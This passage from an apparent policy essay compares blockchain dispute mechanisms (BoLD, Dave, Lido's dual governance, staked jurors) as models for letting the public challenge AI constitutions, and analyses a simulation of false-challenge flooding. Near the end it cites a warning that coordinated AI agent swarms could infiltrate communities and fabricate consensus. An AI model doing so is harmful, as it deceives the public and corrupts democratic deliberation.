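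BoLD also runs all disputes at the same time. A timer for each part of a claim runs only while no rival contests that part, and the protocol combines these timers to decide which claim wins. Alvarez and colleagues show that a dispute ends within

2(C + D),

where C is the longest total time for which an attacker can keep messages off Ethereum, and D is the few hours the moves take otherwise. This limit does not depend on the number of false claims.

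Under the settings listed in L2BEAT's *Arbitrum One*, the limit is 12 days and 17 hours, twice the challenge period. Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD* describes a further two days in which an elected Security Council can intervene if the software has a serious fault. An attacker who cannot block messages causes almost no extra delay, because the dispute then takes about one challenge period, the same as the ordinary wait.

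The guarantee requires at least one honest participant who can afford to answer every false claim.

### What a week of delay costs

Arbitrum's documentation estimates the cost of a week's delay in the worst case, when every user wants to withdraw at once. In October 2024 the network held about $3.4 billion of assets from Ethereum. If that money could earn 5% a year elsewhere, a week's delay would cost its owners 3.4 billion × 0.05 / 52, or about $3.27 million.

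Anyone who posts a claim must deposit 3,600 ETH (Ethereum's currency), worth about $9.2 million at the documentation's exchange rate. For comparison, the table uses the same amount as a hypothetical deposit for the earlier protocol. It treats a challenge period as a week and uses both estimates of what a deposit could buy.

| Extra delay | Harm to users | Attacker's cost, earlier protocol | Attacker's cost, BoLD |
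|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | $3.3 million | $9.2 million | $9.2 million |
| 10 weeks | $33 million | $46–92 million | Not possible |
| 52 weeks | $170 million | $240–480 million | Not possible |

The first week costs the same under both protocols, and in every row the attacker loses more than the users do. A large deposit would therefore have discouraged many attackers even without BoLD, but not someone who gained more from each week than a deposit cost.

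The video company could be in that position. Suppose each week of delay earns it $100,000 and costs it a $50,000 deposit. If it can buy unlimited weeks, it will keep paying for as long as the status quo is profitable. If the total delay is capped at one week, it makes $50,000 once and the developer then adopts the rule. A deposit at least makes obstruction cost money, whereas a US senator today can object with almost no penalty.

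### Who can afford to object?

Under BoLD, a challenger may also need deposits of 555 ETH and 79 ETH as the dispute moves to finer levels of detail. All three deposits total 4,234 ETH, or nearly $11 million, which few individuals could pay themselves. An ArbitrumDAO budget request was for this amount, to be drawn from the treasury that the network's token holders control, to establish one honest participant who could defend the system.

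Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* says that honest participants get their deposits back and share a reward of 1% of the deposits the attackers forfeit. The reward is small because an attacker can secretly back both sides. If the winners received everything the losers forfeited, an attacker who supplied all the deposits on both sides would get all the money back and cause the delay almost for free. With a 1% reward, that attacker still loses 99% of the forfeited deposits.

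A refund helps only people who can afford the deposit upfront, so Arbitrum also lets people pool deposits. Contributors don't need to trust one another, because each can rerun the computation to check the claim before paying in. They have about 6.4 days to raise the money. This is a good solution in principle, but software for automatic pooling is not yet available, according to the FAQ. The Arbitrum Foundation's *AIP*, the proposal to adopt BoLD, says that people must pass an identity check to receive a reward or have their transaction fees repaid.

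The same proposal kept the approved list on Arbitrum Nova, a smaller network that held about $46 million. Arbitrum One's deposit would have been about a fifth of that amount, and a smaller deposit would have made it cheap to cause delays. An AI developer would face the same problem with minor rules, because a deposit large enough to deter a company could easily be more than a patients' group would pay to correct one sentence.

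Deposits can also favour rich attackers. In an exhaustion attack, the attacker posts so many false claims that the defenders run out of money. The attacker could then get a false claim accepted and steal users' funds, a risk that L2BEAT lists for Arbitrum One. *Fraud proofs war* (Donno, 2024) analyses exhaustion attacks for several networks.

Arbitrum set its deposits so that defenders need $1 for every $6.46 an attacker spends. Against an attacker with $1 billion, they would need about $155 million. That is less than 5% of the $3.4 billion they could lose, so they would have a strong reason to contribute, but nobody knows whether they could raise the money in a week.

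### Cheaper deposits and longer disputes

Cartesi, a rival project, tries to make defence affordable for one person. *Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) proposes a tournament in which false claims also have to compete with one another. Doubling the number of false claims adds only a fixed amount to the defender's costs, so an attacker can't realistically exhaust a defender with modest funds. However, the dispute takes longer, between two and five challenge periods.

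Shoup tested the suggested deposit of 3 ETH in *Fraud Proof Protocols*. He helped design BoLD, so he has an interest in the comparison, but the arithmetic is easy to check. One false claim adds 1.75 days of delay even if the attacker blocks no messages, and eight add five days. If users were trying to withdraw a million ETH, the 1.75-day delay would cost them about 240 ETH, 80 times the deposit.

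Shoup told a reader who asked about more ordinary conditions that, at a recent rate of withdrawals, the same attack would cost users only about 1.4 ETH, less than half the 3 ETH deposit. An attacker who waited for one of the occasional withdrawals of 100,000 ETH could cause about 24 ETH of harm. The deposit therefore deters casual obstruction but not a well-timed attack. Dave protects better than BoLD against theft by a rich attacker, but BoLD protects better against delay.

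*BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) proposes another way to help poorer defenders. Winners of early rounds use the losers' deposits to pay for later rounds, so an honest participant needs only a fixed sum to begin. The number of rounds still grows with the number of challengers, but slowly.

Deposits could also rise with each claim. In a scheme that Shoup describes, the first claim requires a deposit of one unit, the second two, and so on. An attacker who posts 100 false claims deposits 5,050 units in total, while a defender who posts the next claim deposits 101. This suits Arbitrum because the honest side needs to post only one claim. An AI rule can have several unrelated defects, so each honest challenge would raise the deposit for the next, and the kidney patients would have to deposit the most if they filed after a flood of challenges.

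Shoup's most promising alternative is to settle a dispute with a mathematical proof that the whole computation is correct. He estimates the proof would cost about 0.8 ETH for an hour of transactions. A defender who could switch to this proof would never need more than about 1.8 ETH, regardless of the number of challengers, and the deposit could fall to 0.16 ETH. This would remove most of the unfairness, but only where a proof is possible.

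### A wait that grows with opposition

Lido uses a graded delay instead of a forfeited deposit. It pools ether from people who want to earn rewards for helping to run Ethereum, and gives them a token called stETH in return. Holders of a different token, LDO, vote on Lido's rules and could pass one that harms stETH holders, so Lido lets stETH holders object by locking up their tokens. Lido's *Dual Governance* gives two thresholds for these objections, at 1% and 10% of all stETH.

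| Share of stETH locked | What happens to approved proposals |
|---|---|
| Less than 1% | They wait the usual three days |
| From 1% to just under 10% | They wait 5 to 45 days, longer as the share grows |
| 10% or more | They wait until the objectors have withdrawn all their locked ether |

If the wait rises linearly between the thresholds, a 4% objection delays proposals by about 18 days. Runtime Verification, a firm that checks software, proved an upper limit on the delay when opposition stays below 10%. Above 10%, the delay has no fixed limit because withdrawals go through a single Ethereum queue that can take weeks or months.

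The delay gives objectors time to leave before a rule applies to them. They do not have to show that the rule is defective, and they keep their money, although some of it can stay locked for 60 to 180 days after a mass withdrawal. Anyone who already holds enough stETH therefore loses little by objecting. When Lido held $33 billion, 1% was $330 million. One very rich holder might have that much even if thousands of small savers together did not.

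An objection also delays every pending proposal, including those nobody objects to, much as one Polish deputy could undo a whole session's laws. *Lido Current State and Protocol Upgrade into Dual Governance* warned that someone could use the vetoes just to disrupt Lido.

The vote on adopting dual governance closed on 30 June 2025, according to Blockworks' *Lido gears up for Dual Governance*, and The Block reported that LDO holders approved it. Lido's *Dual Governance 101* explains the system with invented scenarios, and it is unclear whether objectors have ever reached the 1% threshold.

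A developer could make an AI rule wait longer as more people challenged it. This would stop the video company from causing a long delay alone, but there are also few kidney patients, so the rule that could harm them most would get one of the shortest waits. The developer could instead base the wait on how serious the alleged harm is, but then someone would have to judge its seriousness.

### Most rules have no correct answer to compute

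BoLD and Dave work because a computation has one correct result, which anyone can reproduce. Ethereum can therefore take the deposit from whoever was wrong. Strangers can safely pool money to back the correct claim, and one honest participant is enough to defend it.

A few challenges to AI rules come close to this. The developer could test the pharmacist's challenge by training a model on the draft, asking it about a four-year-old and checking whether it gives the adult dose range. But no computation can settle whether protecting people with kidney disease justifies asking everyone else an extra question. If a referee ruled against the patients on that point, they would lose their deposit for a difference of judgement rather than a false statement.

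Some blockchain systems send questions like this to paid jurors. *Accord* (2026) gives the example of a client and a software developer who disagree about whether the developer delivered work worth about $2,000. Three jurors deposit their own money and then vote. Those who vote for the winning side share the fees and part of what the other jurors lose. A juror therefore earns money by predicting how the others will vote, so a challenge about a minority's unfamiliar medical problem has little chance of winning.

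An attacker can also buy a majority of the jurors' stakes or bribe the jurors. *Accord* calls capture "priced, not impossible" and limits the system to disputes worth less than the cheaper of these two methods would cost. An industry could easily gain more than that from controlling a widely used model's answers about medicines.

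## A simulated AI constitution flooded with false challenges

*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) simulates an AI constitution that anyone can challenge for free, and measures how many dishonest participants it can withstand. In most blockchain dispute systems, by contrast, someone who makes a false challenge loses a deposit. The constitution is meant for "sovereign" models, which a country builds for its own use, and the paper sketches a starting text for a Danish model. Citizens would keep proposing and disputing provisions, and a committee of citizens and developers would decide.

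In this design, a challenge is called a status claim, and it asserts that people genuinely disagree about a provision already in the constitution. If the committee accepts the claim, it marks the provision as contested and records the minority's wording, but the provision stays. A challenge therefore never blocks adoption, so the simulation does not test a gate that requires zero open challenges.

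### How the simulation works

The simulation has 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. Developers hold half the seats, and citizens chosen by lot hold the rest for all 100 rounds. Every provision has a hidden label, harmful or harmless, and a separate 15% chance of being one on which people genuinely disagree. Each round has four steps.

1. Twenty citizens each propose a provision. An honest citizen proposes a harmful one by mistake 5% of the time.
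2. Fifty citizens review existing provisions. An honest reviewer challenges a genuinely disputed provision 70% of the time and any other provision 5% of the time.
3. The proposals and challenges join a single queue, and the committee takes the 20 oldest items.
4. The committee votes on each item, and half of the votes are enough to admit a provision or mark one as contested. An honest member judges harm correctly 85% of the time and disagreement 90% of the time.

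One in five newly settled provisions becomes "core", and nobody can challenge it afterwards. Nothing in the simulation repeals a harmful provision, so the committee's mistakes accumulate.

In the simulation, a committee of fifty honest members would admit a harmful proposal less than once in a million votes, because each member errs independently. A real committee would probably do worse, because its members hear the same arguments and can miss the same problem.

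### Three attacks

In the first attack, dishonest citizens make harmful proposals 90% of the time but review honestly. In the second, they challenge every provision they review, whether or not anyone disagrees about it, and their own proposals are nearly all harmless. In the third, each dishonest citizen follows one of these two strategies, chosen at random. Dishonest citizens who win committee seats nearly always vote for harmful proposals, against sound ones and for any challenge.

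Beltoft and colleagues counted a run as a success if at most 10% of the provisions in the constitution were harmful. They repeated the simulation 30 times for each share of attackers among the citizens, and called the process robust up to the largest share at which at least 95% of runs succeeded. That share was 55% for harmful proposals, 65% for the mixed attack and 80% for false challenges.

| | No attackers | Harmful proposals | False challenges |
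|---|---|---|---|
| Items still waiting at the end | 465 | 444 | 2,737 |
| Share of sound proposals adopted | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Share of genuine challenges granted | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.46 |

The last two columns are averages over every share of attackers from zero to 100%.

The 80% figure understates the danger of false challenges. The test of success covers only provisions the committee has adopted, so a constitution with one harmless provision and thousands of queued items would pass. False challenges reduce throughput much more than harmful proposals do. They also crowd out genuine challenges, so the process fails the minorities it was meant to give a hearing.

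The 55% figure depends partly on luck. When 60% of citizens made harmful proposals, 98% of the provisions in the median run were harmless, yet more than a quarter of the runs failed, probably because the committee never changes. On average, attackers would hold 15 of the 25 citizen seats, and the simulation's voting probabilities imply that about 2% of harmful proposals would then pass. But there is roughly a 15% chance that attackers draw at least 18 seats, and with 18, about 12% of harmful proposals would pass. Replacing some members every few rounds would reduce the harm from such a draw.

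### Why the queue grows even without attackers

The committee can hear 20 items a round, and 20 proposals arrive every round, so there is no spare time for challenges. If each reviewer looks at one provision, an honest reviewer files a challenge with probability

0.15 × 0.7 + 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.1475.

Fifty honest reviewers therefore file about seven challenges a round. If a share f of citizens challenge everything they review, the number of items arriving each round is

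20 + 50[0.1475(1 − f) + f].

| Citizens filing false challenges | Items arriving per round | Excess over capacity | Estimated queue after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.4 | 7.4 | 740 |
| Half | 48.7 | 28.7 | 2,870 |
| All | 70 | 50 | 5,000 |

The estimate rises steadily with f, so its average over all shares of attackers is also 2,870, close to the study's 2,737. When everyone is honest, the estimate is much too high (740 against the study's 465), probably in part because the constitution starts with little to review. The estimate also leaves out the ban on challenging core provisions and counts challenges to provisions that are already contested. But it also ignores the committee's reconsideration of contested provisions every ten rounds, which would lengthen the queue if it used the same capacity.

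At 20 items a round, a new item behind 465 others would wait 23 rounds. Behind 2,737 items, it would wait 137 rounds, longer than the whole simulation. The waiting-time formula for a challenge gate leaves out this delay because it assumes there are enough staff to work on every challenge at once.

Limiting how many challenges each person may file would barely help. Only 5% of citizens review in any round, so the average attacker files about five challenges in the whole run. The flood comes from the large number of attackers. If many of them were fake accounts, checking identities would work better. Without such checks, someone facing 1,000 honest citizens could reach the 55% threshold by creating about 1,220 fake accounts.

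The committee could also split into five panels of ten members. If each panel heard 20 items a round, together they could handle 100, more than the 70 that would arrive if every citizen filed false challenges. With no attackers on the committee, a panel would admit about 1% of harmful proposals. But if 12 of the 50 members were attackers, randomly chosen panels would admit about 20%, while the full committee would admit roughly 0.1%. Panels might therefore be suitable for dismissing false challenges but not for admitting provisions.

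Real offices have the same problem with capacity. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases in which officials or credible outside sources attributed a surge in demand for a government service to AI. The services include courts, benefit offices and public consultations. Submissions became more numerous in 60% of the cases and longer or more complex in 90%. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. The simulation gives every item one place in the queue regardless of length, so it leaves out floods of longer or more complex submissions, which seem to be the more common kind.

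Schmitz and colleagues cannot say how much of each surge AI caused, but they report that governments made submission harder in 14 cases, for instance by restricting access, and introduced their own AI tools in 21. Making submission harder is quick and usually works, but it deters poorer people and those less used to computers first. It may also do little to shorten submissions, although an Irish appeals office hopes that a web form will help, according to TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026). An AI developer would do better to build capacity before it invites challenges than to add a fee during a flood.

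### Recording a disagreement instead of closing it

Beltoft and colleagues do not expect a constitution to resolve every dispute. They would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, and keep the positions the document did not adopt. In the simulation, 95% of the proposals that pass become settled provisions and 5% become underdetermined ones. A provision becomes contested only through a challenge.

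To receive that mark, a disagreement must be genuine and must be held by a constituency rather than one individual. The simulation reduces this test to a single vote, in which a provision stays settled unless half of the committee accepts the challenge. This in effect puts the burden of proof on the challenger. If the committee later reconsiders the provision and no longer finds the disagreement genuine, the provision loses the mark and becomes settled again.

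The case for this approach is that people can often recognise a real disagreement without knowing which side is right. That is plausible, but the simulation provides no evidence for it because it assumes that honest members are more accurate about disagreement than about harm.

According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), Anthropic's earlier experiment with public input produced a constitution that included the principles a majority of voters selected and left minority views aside. With a contested mark, a developer could record those views and at least return to them when circumstances changed.

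Other rule-making bodies already adopt texts while objections remain unresolved. ANSI (2025), which oversees the writing of American national standards, requires a standards body to try to resolve each objection and to give the objector its reasons in writing. If the objection remains, the body must report it to all the voting members, who can then change their votes, but the body can still adopt the standard.

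ICANN's *GNSO Operating Procedures* (2026) apply to working groups on internet domain names. The chair labels each recommendation by its level of support, from full consensus to "strong support but significant opposition" and divergence. The group's report should also present minority views, normally in words supplied by the people who hold them. An AI developer should copy this last rule, because a committee that has just outvoted a minority may not describe its position well.

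In the ibuprofen example, a contested mark would suit a dispute about how many questions the model should ask before it gives a dose. It would be a poor answer to the pharmacist, who found that a child could get an adult dose, because the drafters should correct that mistake rather than record it as a point of view. The video company would have trouble showing that its challenge represented a constituency. If it did, it would get a paragraph in the constitution but would not delay adoption.

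A model still has to act on a contested provision. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that too many of these marks could make a constitution unclear, and hope that methods for training models to serve people with different values will solve this. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) gives reason for caution. It compared how different models responded to generated situations in which two legitimate principles conflicted, and found that wide differences between them strongly predicted problems in the developers' written rules, such as contradictions and ambiguities. Those problems were presumably accidental, and a clearly labelled disagreement might cause less confusion. But the constitution would have to state which text the model follows by default, or whether it should explain both positions to the user.

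### Seats reserved for developers

Developers on the simulated committee are always honest. In a second experiment, Beltoft and colleagues varied how many seats the developers held while attackers used the mixed strategy. The table shows the results when at least 75% of citizens were attackers.

| Seats held by developers | Median share of adopted provisions that were harmless |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
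| A quarter | 0% |
| Half | 58% |
| Three quarters | 100% |
| All | 100% |

Most of this follows from the voting rule. A 50-member committee with about 22 attackers would admit harmful proposals more often than not. If developers hold three quarters of the seats, citizens have only 12 or 13, so the committee would be safe even if every citizen were an attacker.

By the same arithmetic, 22 dishonest developers could push harmful provisions through even if every citizen on the committee voted honestly. The simulation does not test this danger because every run assumes there are no dishonest developers. The result therefore shows that giving control to honest people protects a constitution, and 38 honest citizens would protect it equally well.

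Developers can get things wrong without being malicious. Fortune (2025) reported that an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok without asking for approval. The new instructions were to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Users could point out the change because xAI lets them read the instructions, and the company then reversed it. These outsiders needed access to the text to correct the developer, but not seats on a committee. Anthropic also guards against its own possible bad faith by instructing Claude, in its constitution, to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately even if Anthropic asks.

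ANSI's traditional test of balance would limit developers to much less than a 75% share. No interest group, such as producers or users, may hold more than a third of the seats on a body that writes safety standards, or a majority on any other standards body. In the simulation, a limit of one third would leave developers 16 seats. A rough calculation from the voting probabilities suggests that the process could then tolerate about 40% of citizens making harmful proposals, down from 55%. That reduction may be acceptable to ensure that developers cannot carry a vote by themselves, especially if the developer checks that each citizen is a real person.

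Beltoft and colleagues recognise that a 75% share would reduce citizens' real power. They also warn of "participation washing", in which a developer collects the public's views and then ignores them. They think this is hard to prevent through design and urge developers to take contributions seriously. A duty to answer each challenge in writing, as US agencies must answer significant comments, would be a stronger safeguard.

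### What a zero-open-challenge gate would add

Challenges in the simulation never delay a provision, so its results probably understate how much the same attackers could obstruct a stricter gate. Suppose instead that the committee could adopt a draft only after ruling on every challenge to it, and that citizens spent their reviews on drafts. If half of the citizens were attackers, each round would bring 20 new drafts and 25 false challenges. If each attacker picked one of those drafts at random, the probability that none of them challenged a given draft would be (19/20)^25, or about 28%.

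Beltoft and colleagues assume that attackers act independently. If attackers instead divided the drafts among themselves, 40% of the citizens would be enough to challenge every draft. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that groups of AI agents could coordinate by themselves, infiltrate communities and fabricate consensus. Such a group could easily divide 20 drafts among its members.

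The delays would also be long. If half of the citizens file false challenges, the queue grows by about 29 items a round even though the committee hears 20, so a challenge filed in round t waits about 1.4t rounds. Any draft challenged after round 41 would still be waiting when the simulation ended. Even if every citizen were honest, drafts challenged after about round 73 would not be heard in time. A waiting draft could also attract further challenges, and each would join the back of the queue.

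In this model, the gate would offer little protection in return, because disagreement about a provision is unrelated to whether it is harmful. Challenges would hold up sound and harmful drafts equally often. Real challenges can be much more informative, as the pharmacist's was. A fair simulation of a gate would make reviewers more likely to challenge harmful drafts and let the committee learn from their challenges.

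The committee could dismiss false challenges when it reached them. If each challenge instead stayed open until the challenger withdrew it, hiring more reviewers would not help. Attackers who picked drafts at random would leave about 28% of drafts with a chance of adoption, and coordinated attackers would leave none.
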